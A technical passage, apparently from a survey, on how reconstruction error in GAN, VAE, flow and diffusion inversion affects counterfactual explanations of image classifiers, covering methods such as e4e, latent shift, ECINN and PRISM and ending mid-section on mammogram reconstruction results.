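Inversion with a fixed generator can fail either because no latent code reproduces the photograph or because the search doesn't find one that does.

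The first problem seems almost unavoidable. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, while even a code in W+ has only 9,216, not counting the noise maps. The pixels in a photograph are far from random, but every photograph contains details, such as the exact position of each hair, that such a short code can't record.

Karras and colleagues ran a test that helps distinguish the two problems. They projected the generator's own images and real photographs from its training set into W. A generated image has a perfect code by construction, so any remaining error comes from the search. With StyleGAN2, the reconstructions of generated images were almost perfect, while those of real photographs differed clearly from the originals. The paper plots the LPIPS distances for faces and cars as histograms, without averages. The distances were so much lower for generated images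 that an image could almost always be identified as generated from its LPIPS distance alone.

The original StyleGAN did worse on the same test. Even for its own images, the search often found only a reasonably close match, with a different background. Karras and colleagues suspect that the mapping from code to image was too complicated for the search. They trained StyleGAN2 with a penalty that encourages a fixed-size step in W to change the image by a fixed amount, which made the generator much easier to invert.

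So the search caused much of the error with the original StyleGAN, while most of StyleGAN2's error on photographs probably comes from the limits of W. This isn't quite proof, because a search that works well on generated images could still get stuck on real ones.

An experiment by Abdal and colleagues shows that W+ doesn't remove search errors. They inverted a photograph, then inverted the reconstruction, and repeated this seven times. From the second round on, each input was an image the generator had produced, so an exact code existed. The pictures still lost a little more detail in every round.

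A generator may not be able to reproduce a photograph it was trained on. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that an ordinary GAN had trouble reconstructing most of the 50,000 real images sampled from its training set.

### Objects that the generator leaves out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied which objects GANs leave out of their images. For GANs trained to generate churches or bedrooms, they used another network to label every pixel of 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes. Then they compared how much area each class covered in the two sets.

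Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, generated church images in which people, cars and fences covered less area than in the real photographs. Its bedroom images had too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN matched the real bedrooms more closely but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

These totals don't reveal what happens to a particular photograph, and ordinary inversion couldn't settle that either. Gradient descent on the code failed to recover even Progressive GAN's own images. Bau and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem:

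1. Split the generator into its early layers and its later layers.
2. Train an encoder, layer by layer, to make a first guess at the photograph's code.
3. Run this guess through the early layers to get a set of intermediate features.
4. Adjust these features, instead of the code, until the later layers produce the best match.

The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce an object, the whole generator can't either. The method recovered generated images with an accuracy above 99%, so a large error on a photograph is unlikely to come from a failed search. Because the method penalises features that stray far from the first guess, a missing object is strong but not conclusive evidence that the generator can't produce it.

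The generator left these objects out entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them, and filled the space with plausible scenery. One reconstruction omitted a person standing in front of a church. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the result looked like a bed with a white sheet.

Missing objects are worse than blur for an explanation, because nothing in the reconstruction looks wrong. For example, a classifier might label a street as busy when it contains people. A generator that can't draw people will leave them out of the reconstruction, and it can't produce a counterfactual in which they appear or disappear. The explanation might then attribute the decision to something the generator can draw, such as the colour of the sky.

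Rarity only partly explains why generators omit objects. Bau and colleagues note that the church generator omitted people but drew some classes, such as fountains, that were less common in the training photographs. They suggest that generators skip objects that are hard to draw, but leave the exact reason open. An important feature can therefore be lost in inversion even if it is common in the training data.

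### Distortion and editability

A more flexible latent space allows lower reconstruction error, but codes that reproduce a photograph more closely often respond worse to edits. Researchers call this the distortion–editability trade-off, where distortion means the difference between the original and its reconstruction.

Tov and colleagues illustrate the cause with a tiny generator that has two layers and takes one number for each. During training, both layers always receive the same number, so every training code, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), lies on a diagonal line. This line corresponds to W, and the whole plane corresponds to W+. Suppose the code that best reproduces a photograph is (1, 3). The closest code on the line, (2, 2), reproduces it less accurately, but the generator was not trained on (1, 3) or on the codes that an edit would reach from there.

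In an extreme case, Abdal and colleagues found that a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could produce recognisable cars, cats and paintings from codes in W+. When they interpolated between the codes of two such pictures, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They suspect that the early layers still generate a face and the later layers overwrite it. Although such a code can reconstruct a car, moving it in a direction meant for faces or cars is unlikely to change the image in a sensible way.

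e4e deliberately keeps its codes close to W. One penalty keeps the offsets between layers small:

Σ‖Δᵢ‖.

The other penalty uses a small discriminator that learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from codes in W, and training pushes the encoder to make them indistinguishable. To measure the effect of the penalties, Tov and colleagues compared e4e with the same encoder without either penalty. For faces, this plain version is equivalent to pSp.

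Both encoders were given 5,000 faces generated from known codes in W. The average distance between the recovered and true codes was 365 for the plain encoder and 58 for e4e. Very different codes can evidently produce similar pictures, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the encoder has found a sensible code.

Their main results were these:

| | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, plain encoder | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
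| LPIPS, e4e | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| People who found e4e's reconstructions more realistic | 56% | 74% | 94% |
| People who found e4e's edited images more realistic | 86% | 82% | 87% |

The preferences come from 87 people who compared pairs of images. For faces, their preferences were split almost evenly between the two encoders before the edit and very unevenly after it. With the plain encoder, changing the viewpoint warped the shape of cars, and other edits produced unrealistic hair. In one picture of a white horse, the plain encoder kept the saddle but gave the horse an unconvincing head, while e4e produced a realistic head but lost details such as the saddle.

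Tov and colleagues also introduced a numerical test, latent editing consistency:

1. Invert a photograph and edit the code.
2. Generate the edited image and invert that image.
3. Undo the edit in the new code.
4. Measure the distance between the result and the code from step 1.

A perfect encoder would give a distance of 0. On faces, the average distance was 54.7 for the plain encoder and 22.3 for e4e. On cars, it was 135.2 for the plain encoder and 48.9 for e4e.

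The evidence for the trade-off is good but has gaps. The participants judged realism, and an edit can look realistic while changing things it should have left alone. The consistency score is a distance between codes, and the plain encoder's codes are much more spread out, so part of the difference may be due to scale. FID and another automatic measure of realism gave mostly contradictory results. On cars, e4e had better edits without measurably more distortion, so the trade-off doesn't always occur.

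Other work supports the same conclusion, though. Zhu, Shen and colleagues inverted 7,000 real faces and could predict age, gender, glasses and pose much better from their in-domain codes than from codes found by plain optimisation. A longer paper on the same method, *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability*, also reports the trade-off in experiments that vary the encoder, the starting point and the latent space.

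PTI only partly avoids the trade-off by taking an editable code from W and putting the missing detail into the generator's weights. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) shows that the quality of the first step still affects the final result. Searching longer for the code reduced the final error but made the image harder to edit, possibly because the code was fitted too closely to that one image.

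The choice of inversion method affects both b and e. A W+ code from a long search leaves a small residual and will often give a small b, but e may then include the effect on the classifier of artefacts unrelated to the requested change, such as warped cars or strange hair. A code near W gives a cleaner edit but a less faithful reconstruction, so b and the interaction term may be larger. Running the classifier on x̂ can't reveal editing artefacts, because e covers everything that changes between x̂ and x̃. Someone has to look at the edited images or test them separately.

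Methods that search for the edit by following the classifier's gradient have 18 times as many numbers to adjust in W+ as in W, and many combinations of those numbers never occurred when the generator was trained. This probably makes it easier to change the classifier's output through odd details instead of a meaningful change, which is the problem that led researchers to use generators.

### GAN inversion in 2025 and 2026

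Recent GAN papers still use the same methods. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) describes optimisation as precise but computationally demanding, and encoders as faster but less precise. It uses a modified pSp encoder for users' photographs, which the system has to process in real time, and optimisation for the reference pictures, whose codes the system can store and reuse.

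Work on three-dimensional heads follows the two steps of PTI. *From Blurry to Believable* (2026) first searches W+ and then slightly tunes the generator. *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026) also uses PTI and points out that mistakes in estimating which way the head faces add to the error, because the method needs this direction to line up the reconstruction with the photograph. These estimates are often wrong for profiles and views from behind, so researchers usually evaluate inversion on frontal views, and their figures may be too optimistic for other photographs.

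Reconstruction error is now small for methods that can change more than the latent code, but methods that change only the code still lose visible detail. In 2021, tuning the generator reduced LPIPS for faces to about 0.09. In He and Gori's 2026 study of brain scans, editing the generator's intermediate features as well as the code left very little error. The same method could leave larger errors on other kinds of images, because scans of healthy brains resemble each other far more than ordinary photographs do.

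A lower reconstruction error also doesn't mean that the result is better for a later task. For this reason, *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026), which refines an encoder's codes after training, evaluates the refinement by its contribution to the anomaly score used to find abnormal images.

Inversion research has also spread to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise (e.g. *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction*, 2026). *SSI-DM* (2026) describes a trade-off similar to the one in GANs. Its method adds noise to the photograph before inverting it. Too little noise leaves visible artefacts in the reconstruction, and too much makes it less faithful to the original, so the paper recommends an amount in between.

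## Reconstruction in VAEs, flows and diffusion models

A VAE already has an encoder for inversion and is trained to reconstruct its inputs accurately, but its reconstructions are usually blurry. Normalising flows have no reconstruction error because they are generators that can be run backwards exactly. Many diffusion models do have reconstruction error because they work on the codes of a VAE.

### Why VAEs lose detail

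Part of the loss occurs because the code, often called the bottleneck, is small. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a VAE that compresses colour pictures of galaxies from 49,152 numbers to 64. The decoder has to fill in any detail that those 64 numbers don't encode.

Its best guess is an average. VAEs commonly treat the pixels as independent, each with normally distributed noise of variance τ², which makes the reconstruction term

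log p(x|z) = −‖x − G(z)‖²/(2τ²) + constant.

Suppose the code records a thin white hair on a black background, but not which of two neighbouring pixels it crosses. With black as 0 and white as 1, a sharp guess is right half the time and gets both pixels wrong otherwise, so its expected squared error is 1. Painting both pixels grey gives an error of only 0.5. Training therefore favours grey, and details in uncertain positions blur. A GAN's discriminator would learn to recognise the grey smear as fake, so a GAN tends to draw a sharp hair that may be in the wrong place.

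The KL penalty makes the decoder more uncertain. The encoder adds random noise to each code, and the penalty discourages it from spreading the codes far enough apart for the noise not to matter. The codes of similar images then overlap, and the decoder averages over those images. Many VAEs give the penalty a weight β and maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, this is the original objective. Raising β costs detail, and if the encoder and decoder are both linear, the loss has a simple formula. Take an independent feature whose variance across the training images is V. On average, the reconstruction keeps the fraction

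1 − βτ²/V

of the feature's distance from its average value. If V is smaller than βτ², the feature disappears altogether. With βτ² = 1, a feature with a variance of 10 keeps 90% of its deviation, one with a variance of 2 keeps 50%, and one with a variance of 0.8 is lost. Doubling β reduces these figures to 80%, 0% and 0%.

Real VAEs aren't linear, but the formula shows why they may lose features that contribute little to the pixel variance. A small lung nodule covers few pixels, and most patients don't have one, so a VAE could lose it with little increase in reconstruction error, even though it decides the diagnosis. The reconstruction also shifts such features towards the average, which could give b the same sign for many patients.

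The formula depends on β and τ² only through their product, so values of β from different papers are comparable only if the papers assume the same pixel noise.

Researchers still have a reason to raise β in a conditional VAE, where the decoder receives the image's attributes, such as "smiling", along with the code. To edit the image, the user changes the attribute and keeps the code. If the code already contains the smile, the decoder can ignore the attribute, and the edit does nothing. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) explains that a higher β makes this less likely because training can no longer focus on reconstruction alone.

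### The composition test

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* turns the composition rule, that an edit which changes nothing should return the same image, into a measurement. Let f(x, a, a′) be the model's output for image x when its attributes change from a to a′. The test requests no change m times in a row and measures the distance from the original:

composition(m) = d(x, f⁽ᵐ⁾(x, a, a)).

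The paper uses the L1 distance, averaged over pixels. A score of 0 is perfect, and repetition makes small errors easier to see.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits in random colours, with the digit and its colour as the attributes. A separate classifier checked whether an edit had produced the requested digit.

| Model | Composition after one round | Correct digit after an edit |
|---|---|---|
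| Returning the original unchanged | 0 | 10.5% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 5.98 | 98.7% |
| VAE, β = 2 | 6.86 | 99.5% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% |

Raising β from 1 to 2 made reconstruction slightly worse and edits slightly more successful, as expected. The VAE without its encoder did not use the input image and generated a random digit with the right attributes. After ten rounds, the ordinary VAE with β = 1 scored 17.36, almost as bad as the VAE without its encoder.

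The GAN scored well on composition error, but the researchers had trained it to reduce that error by adding it to the training loss.

Correlations in the training data made reconstruction worse. The score of the VAE with β = 1 rose from 5.98 to 9.20 when each digit had its own narrow range of colours in training but the test images combined digits and colours freely. Giving 1% of the training images a random colour lowered the score to 6.68. A few unusual examples can evidently help a lot, which matters for audits that compare common and rare groups.

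A good score doesn't always mean that the encoder works well. On computer-drawn scenes with six attributes, including the shape, size and colour of an object, a VAE scored 1.62 after one round and again after ten. The attributes determined these pictures completely, so the decoder could redraw them from the attributes without using the encoder's code. Photographs, by contrast, always contain details that no list of attributes covers.

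### Hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE divides the code into groups, from a few numbers for the overall layout to many numbers for fine detail. The model predicts each group from the coarser ones, and the KL penalty measures only the difference between this prediction and the encoder's output for the image. Fine detail can then have its own part of the code instead of sharing a few dozen numbers with the layout.

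Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, ran the composition test on ordinary VAEs, hierarchical VAEs and GANs. The table gives the LPIPS distance from the original after one round and after ten:

| Images | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.026, 0.075 | 0.006, 0.024 | 0.049, 0.184 |
| Faces, two attributes | 0.295, 0.424 | 0.063, 0.200 | 0.290, 0.462 |
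| Faces, four attributes | 0.282, 0.412 | 0.122, 0.240 | 0.276, 0.490 |
| Brain scans | 0.306, 0.384 | 0.101, 0.156 | 0.268, 0.323 |

The hierarchical VAE was clearly the best in every row of the table. The ordinary VAE and the GAN had similar scores on faces and brain scans but made different errors. The VAE blurred its images but kept their structure. The GAN produced sharp images but altered facial features and backgrounds, and it distorted the grey and white matter in brain scans. Such distortion could be worse than blur for a classifier that detects shrinking tissue.

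*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) also found that a hierarchical VAE reproduced scans best, even after ten rounds of reconstruction, and that GANs did worst. When the researchers repeatedly made an edit and reversed it, one GAN enlarged the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Enlarged ventricles are a sign of Alzheimer's disease, so this error could push a classifier's score in one direction.

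The choice of distance affects the results. On faces with two attributes, the GAN scored best on L1 distance and the hierarchical VAE scored worst. The ordinary VAE's L1 distance even improved slightly between the first round and the tenth, although its pictures visibly deteriorated. Melistas and colleagues concluded that L1 is uninformative for natural images and added LPIPS, a perceptual distance. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* had avoided perceptual distances because they depend on the data used to train the underlying network. That concern is fair, but the LPIPS results are much more believable for faces.

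One feature of the benchmark is puzzling. Its VAEs output a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel, and they compute the edited image as

x* = μ* + (σ*/σ)(x − μ),

where μ* and σ* are the values after the edit. The term x − μ carries over detail that the decoder missed. If the edit changes nothing, μ* = μ and σ* = σ, and the formula returns x exactly. The measured errors are not zero, so the test can't have applied this formula with the same code throughout. Drawing a new random code for the second step would be one possible cause.

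Here too, better reconstruction came with less accurate edits. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* tested a hierarchical VAE with 42 groups of latent variables on small face pictures. When the researchers inferred all 42 groups from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7, and the edited smiles had an F1 score of 0.85 (a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when there are no errors). When they inferred only eight groups, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error also rose, to 20.9.

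Melistas and colleagues found that their hierarchical VAE ignored the attributes on CelebA. They fixed this with extra training that used classifiers to check the edited attributes, but they warn that this can pass the classifiers' biases on to the generator. The model still failed on 256 by 256 pixel faces, so its advantage in the table applies only to small images.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image gets a perfect composition score but is useless for counterfactuals. Composition is tested without making an edit, so the score doesn't show whether edits work. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes stricter versions of the test, such as checking that several edits give the same image whether the model makes them one at a time or all together.

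The composition test, like the distances it relies on, doesn't use the classifier being explained, so it can't replace a measurement of b. Only the first round of the test matters for b, because an explanation normally inverts the photograph only once.

### Latent shift

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found with chest X-rays that the best reconstruction doesn't necessarily give the best explanation. They used a plain autoencoder, with an encoder E and a decoder D but no KL penalty or random noise. They trained it to minimise a mix of squared and absolute pixel errors. Because it is trained without the classifier, the same autoencoder can be used with any classifier that gradients can pass through.

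To explain a prediction, the method encodes the X-ray as z = E(x) and computes

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x′_λ = D(z_λ).

Here f is the classifier's output for one disease. The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the code raises that output fastest, and the method computes it only once. λ sets how far the code moves, with positive values making the disease more visible and negative values removing it. Cohen and colleagues decode a series of these codes and play the images as a short animation.

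The range of λ is chosen so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other, because the disease is easiest to see when it disappears.

At λ = 0, the image is the unedited reconstruction x̂, which the method uses as its baseline. To make a still picture, it subtracts x̂ from each shifted image and records the largest absolute change at each pixel. The picture therefore shows only the changes that the shift made, not the residual.

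But Cohen and colleagues also expect the shifted image to get a higher output than the original, f(x′_λ) > f(x), and the formula doesn't ensure this. If g is the gradient, then for small λ

f(x′_λ) ≈ f(x̂) + λ‖g‖².

The shift raises the output above the reconstruction's output. In the paper's check, reconstruction alone lowered the output by an average of 0.12 for images labelled with the disease and 0.04 for images without it, so a small positive shift could still leave the output below that of the original X-ray.

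Their experiment on the size of the bottleneck used predictions of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They trained autoencoders with codes of different sizes and applied latent shift to the same X-ray:

- With a large code, the reconstruction kept more detail, but the shift made spotty changes around the heart that didn't clearly alter its size.
- With a smaller code, the shift seemed to control the size of the heart.
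- With a very small code, the reconstruction lost features such as the ribs.

The chosen code has 4,608 numbers, about a tenth of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 X-ray. It was probably kept to this size because a larger code lets the gradient change more small details separately, as W+ codes do in a GAN.

The evidence is mostly visual. Cohen and colleagues also measured how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with boxes drawn by experts, but on only ten images. The main text reports more overlap for larger codes, while the appendix finds no strong trend. The overlap also fell late in training, when reconstruction was still improving. Cohen and colleagues suspect that learning the last small details made it harder to control large features.

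Two radiologists then judged 240 predictions, half of them false positives, using latent shift and older methods that highlight important pixels. Latent shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but didn't help them spot the false positives.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a chain of layers that each have an exact inverse. Its code has as many numbers as the image, so there is no bottleneck. If F turns an image into a code, the generator is F⁻¹, and

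x̂ = F⁻¹(F(x)) = x.

The residual r, the reconstruction shift b and the interaction term are therefore all zero, so the whole change in score is the edit effect e.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, use a flow that is itself the classifier. Each class has a centre in the space of codes, and the predicted class is the one whose centre is nearest. For an image in class p and a target class q, the counterfactual is

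x̃ = F⁻¹(F(x) + αΔ).

Here Δ is the average code of the training images that the network puts in class q, minus the same average for class p. Let w be the vector from the centre of p to the centre of q, m the midpoint between them and z = F(x). The edit reaches the boundary between the two classes at

α₀ = w·(m − z)/(w·Δ).

Setting α = α₀ gives an image for which the classifier assigns equal probability to both classes. A second image, with α = 0.8 + α₀/2, lies well inside the target class. Each image requires only one pass through the network and one pass back, with no search.

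In one test, Hvilshøj and colleagues gave images of digits random new labels and encoded each label as the position of one white pixel in a ten-pixel column in the corner. The counterfactuals moved the white pixel and left the digit unchanged. A VAE could easily lose such a small mark in reconstruction, even though the classifier's decision depends entirely on it.

Hvilshøj and colleagues rely on the network's design to make inversion exact and don't measure the error. Rounding errors can still build up in a deep network, so comparing x̂ with x would be a sensible check. The larger limitation is that the method explains only invertible classifiers. On faces, their classifier was wrong about smiling 7.4% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a standard network.

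Dombrowski and colleagues remove that limitation by training the flow separately from the classifier. Their diffeomorphic counterfactuals (a diffeomorphism is a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse) come from following the classifier's gradient in the space of codes. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, a small step of size η changes the image by about

ηJJᵀ∇s.

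A gradient step of size η in pixel space changes an image by η∇s, where s is the classifier's score for the target class. The same step in a flow's latent space changes the image, to first order, by ηJJᵀ∇s, where J is the Jacobian of the map from latent space to pixels. In a well-trained flow, multiplying by JJᵀ strengthens directions in which realistic images vary and weakens the others, so it suppresses the noise of an ordinary adversarial example. Versions of the method that use GANs and VAEs are called approximate because inversion is no longer exact.

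### Flow matching on compressed codes

Flow-based methods don't necessarily invert a photograph exactly. LeapFactual uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every point in the space of codes. The method moves a code backwards along these velocities under its current class label, which removes information about the class, and then forwards under the target label. If both directions use the same label and step size, the code returns to its starting point, apart from small numerical errors.

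That starting point, however, comes from a VAE encoder or from GAN inversion. Although the flow is reversible, returning to the starting point gives the reconstruction x̂, not the photograph x, because the compression before the flow is irreversible.

Cao and colleagues' algorithm takes an image's current class from its reconstruction, so it can start from a different class than the classifier gave the original image. Their evaluation mostly avoids this gap between image and reconstruction. For handwritten digits, they compare the shape of each counterfactual with that of the reconstruction. For faces, they use images generated by StyleGAN3, which need no inversion.

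These choices make sense for comparing editing methods. LeapFactual reached the target class for 98.7% of the digits, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary gradient search using the same VAE, and changed stroke thickness about half as much. But the results don't show how closely its counterfactuals match real photographs.

### Diffusion models

In some diffusion models, every denoising step is deterministic, so a program can run the steps backwards to find the noise for a given image and then forwards to reconstruct it. The steps are approximations, so the reconstruction has a small error. Stable Diffusion runs on the codes of a VAE, so its reconstructions also include the VAE's error.

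*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) adapts Stable Diffusion to 512 by 512 pixel chest X-rays. It keeps Stable Diffusion's VAE unchanged and trains only the denoising network. A user edits an X-ray by changing a text description, for example from "severe pleural effusion" to "no finding".

Kumar and colleagues checked the inversion directly by reconstructing X-rays without editing them and running a classifier on the originals and the reconstructions. They report that the changes in the classifier's logits, which measure b, were "close to zero".

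They give no figures for it and don't state the number of images. It is also unclear whether every change was small or only the average.

The reconstructions also did not reproduce the small text in the corners of the X-rays. This is harmless if the classifier ignores the text, but a classifier that had learned to recognise a hospital from this text could change its prediction when the text is lost. The check covers one classifier and would need to be repeated for another.

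Kumar and colleagues' other measurements combine inversion and editing. When PRISM removed medical devices, the average pixel difference from the original was 0.031, compared with 0.091 for an older GAN method. PRISM's edits also changed the classifier's prediction more, but they used a different classifier for each method, so the changes can't be compared. They discarded edits that didn't match the new text well enough, which probably makes the remaining ones look better.

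The composition test doesn't suit every diffusion model. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines it as usual, as the L1 distance between the original image and the output of an edit that requests no change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits the test as ill-defined for its method. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the requested attributes by a chosen factor, so even requesting the attributes an image already has can change it. Turning guidance off would improve the score, but the score would then apply to a different procedure from the one that makes the edits.

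### Errors that remain after exact inversion

Unrequested changes, like those in Denton and colleagues' make-up edits, also occur with newer methods. When PRISM edited an image to remove signs of an enlarged heart, it also removed the patient's pacemaker, but it left the pacemaker in place when it removed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. In another example, removing medical devices made the patient look more female.

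If PRISM removes both the enlarged heart and the pacemaker and the classifier's output then falls, the edit alone doesn't show which of the two mattered. PRISM doesn't use the classifier when it edits, so the combination of changes comes from the generator and shouldn't count as evidence about the classifier.

ECINN has a similar result with a different explanation. Its edits for "wearing lipstick" and "wearing heavy make-up" changed almost the same parts of the face. Because the generator and the classifier are the same network, Hvilshøj and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier had learned to detect make-up in general instead of lipstick. That is plausible, but the edit moves the code along the difference between class averages, which also includes any other feature that tends to accompany lipstick in the photographs.

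Exact inversion doesn't guarantee a realistic edit either. ECINN reproduces an unedited face perfectly, but it struggled to open and close mouths, and some of its edited faces had small artefacts. Hvilshøj and colleagues expect a larger network to fix this.

A classifier can also assign an image to the target class when the image doesn't look like that class. Cao and colleagues trained one galaxy classifier on 20% of their data and a stronger one on all of it. The weaker classifier assigned 98% of LeapFactual's counterfactuals to the target class, but the stronger one assigned only 47%. Moving the codes further into the target class raised the stronger classifier's figure to 82%, but also raised the LPIPS distance from 0.065 to 0.132.

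The larger change is better for showing what a galaxy of the other type looks like. For explaining the weaker classifier, I think the smaller change is more faithful, because it shows how small a change was enough to alter that classifier's answer.

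## What classifiers predict on unedited reconstructions

The simplest way to measure the reconstruction shift b is to invert an image, leave its code alone, and compare the classifier's outputs on the original and the reconstruction. Kumar and colleagues did this with chest X-rays and found that the outputs changed by close to zero. This check is easy to score, as is the composition test, which Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out doesn't require knowing how the true counterfactual would look.

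Researchers who run the classifier on reconstructions often report only its accuracy, which can stay the same even when many individual predictions change.

### GAN reconstructions of faces, cars, cats and small photographs

*Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) is about making classifiers more accurate, not explaining them. Its method averages a classifier's predictions on a photograph and about 30 variations of it made by a GAN. This works only if the classifier treats the GAN's version of a photograph much like the photograph itself, so the paper also tests classifiers on unedited reconstructions.

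They used a hybrid inversion method. An encoder, trained on images that StyleGAN2 had generated from known codes, predicted an initial code in W+. An optimiser then adjusted the code for 500 steps to reduce the sum of the L1 distance and LPIPS, with a penalty for moving far from the initial code. This took 30 to 45 seconds per image.

The faces came from CelebA-HQ, which has 30,000 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. Chai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each label on 24,183 real photographs and kept 2,824 for testing. The smile classifier was right on 93.6% of the original test photographs. On the reconstructions, its accuracy depended slightly on how long the optimiser had run:

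| Optimisation steps | L1 | LPIPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (encoder only) | 0.172 | 0.443 | 92.2% |
| 50 | 0.104 | 0.252 | 93.2% |
| 250 | 0.080 | 0.179 | 93.6% |
| 500 | 0.073 | 0.152 | 93.4% |

The encoder's reconstructions were poor, but they lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, a net loss of about 40 correctly classified faces. The last 250 steps lowered LPIPS by another 15% without improving accuracy. The difference between 93.6% and 93.4% is about six faces, too few to be meaningful.

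Smiling is a favourable case because every face has a mouth, in roughly the same place in each aligned photograph, and the generator was trained on 70,000 faces. The classifier also shrinks each image from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side before processing it, which probably removes much of the finest detail that inversion loses.

Results were much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A classifier trained on the originals got 95.04% of the original test images right but only 84.68% of their reconstructions. Accuracy fell even though Chai and colleagues used a different inversion method for these images, which gave the generator strong information about each image's content. They predicted the class of each photograph, gave it to the generator as an input, and started a 200-step search from the average code for that class.

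For cars and cats, they report accuracy for the averaged predictions but not for reconstructions alone. They sorted the cars into three types (SUVs, sedans and a class labelled "cab") because the generator couldn't reproduce the details that identify a make and model. Adding GAN variations raised accuracy on the cars from 96.6% to 96.9%. With 12 breeds of cat, the variations didn't help a classifier trained only on real photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they report that inversion made performance substantially worse, but give no figure. Reconstructions seem to preserve less of the detail a classifier uses when the images are more varied and the distinctions between classes are finer.

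Chai and colleagues also found that the face test images with the highest LPIPS contained text, large headwear or objects other than a face, while the worst car and cat images had detailed textures, complex backgrounds or unusual poses. Text is still difficult for newer models. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports text scores of 37 to 81 out of 100 at 256 by 256 pixels for the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3, on a benchmark of text and face reconstruction.

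Chai and colleagues tried ignoring the GAN's images whenever the reconstruction error was above a cutoff. This worked about as well as using no cutoff and just choosing how much weight to give the GAN's images in the average. The size of the error again predicted the classifier's behaviour poorly.

### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Suppose a smile classifier sees 100 photographs, 50 of smiling faces and 50 of others. Inversion either leaves a score alone or raises it by 1:

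| Face | Decision on original | Decision on reconstruction | Images | Shift b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | smiling | smiling | 42 | 0 |
| smiling | not smiling | smiling | 8 | +1 |
| not smiling | not smiling | not smiling | 40 | 0 |
| not smiling | not smiling | smiling | 8 | +1 |
| not smiling | smiling | smiling | 2 | 0 |

The classifier is right on 90 originals and 90 reconstructions, so its accuracy is unchanged. But inversion corrects eight mistakes and introduces eight new ones, so decision preservation, the share of images that keep their class, is only 84%.

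All 16 changes were also from "not smiling" to "smiling". The classifier labelled 56 of the originals "not smiling", so inversion alone changed the label of 29% of them. A method for adding smiles would start with a 29% success rate before making any edit, and the accuracy figures would not show this.

The mean score shift here is +0.16, which shows the direction of the change. If half of the changes went the other way, the mean could be zero while accuracy and decision preservation stayed the same. Inversion could also raise every score by 0.5 without moving any across 0. Decision preservation would then be 100%, but every edit effect measured from the original would be off by 0.5. The mean absolute shift would be above zero in both cases, but it doesn't show direction.

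The classifier's error rates on originals and reconstructions limit how many decisions can have changed. When it gives different answers for an original and its reconstruction, at least one is wrong, so the share of changed decisions can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. It also can't be smaller than the difference between them. For the smile classifier after 500 steps, the error rates were 6.4% and 6.6%, so inversion changed between 0.2% and 13% of its decisions. On CIFAR-10, inversion changed between 10.4% and 20.3%.

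For smiling, that range is too wide to be much use. It could mean that inversion is almost harmless, or that the classifier makes entirely different mistakes on the reconstructions than on the originals. Chai and colleagues cared about accuracy, so they had no reason to count changed decisions, but anyone who cites their result as evidence that inversion preserves a classifier's behaviour needs that count.

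*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where adding irrelevant context to a question can flip individual answers in ways that may not show up in aggregate accuracy.

### Changed diagnoses in mammograms

Bertrand and Cardei (2026) measured both accuracy and decision preservation in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*. They cropped the suspicious regions from mammograms and trained three classifiers. One distinguished masses from calcifications (small deposits of calcium), and the other two classified a mass or a calcification as benign or malignant. They then froze the classifiers and ran them on 520 test images and their reconstructions.

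Three kinds of model made the reconstructions. The VAE-GAN is a VAE with a discriminator added to sharpen its output. The VQ-VAE-GAN is the same network, except that it builds its code from a list of 512 learned vectors. The third is a diffusion model used with SDEdit, a method that adds a chosen amount of noise to an image and then removes it. These are the results for the 271 masses:

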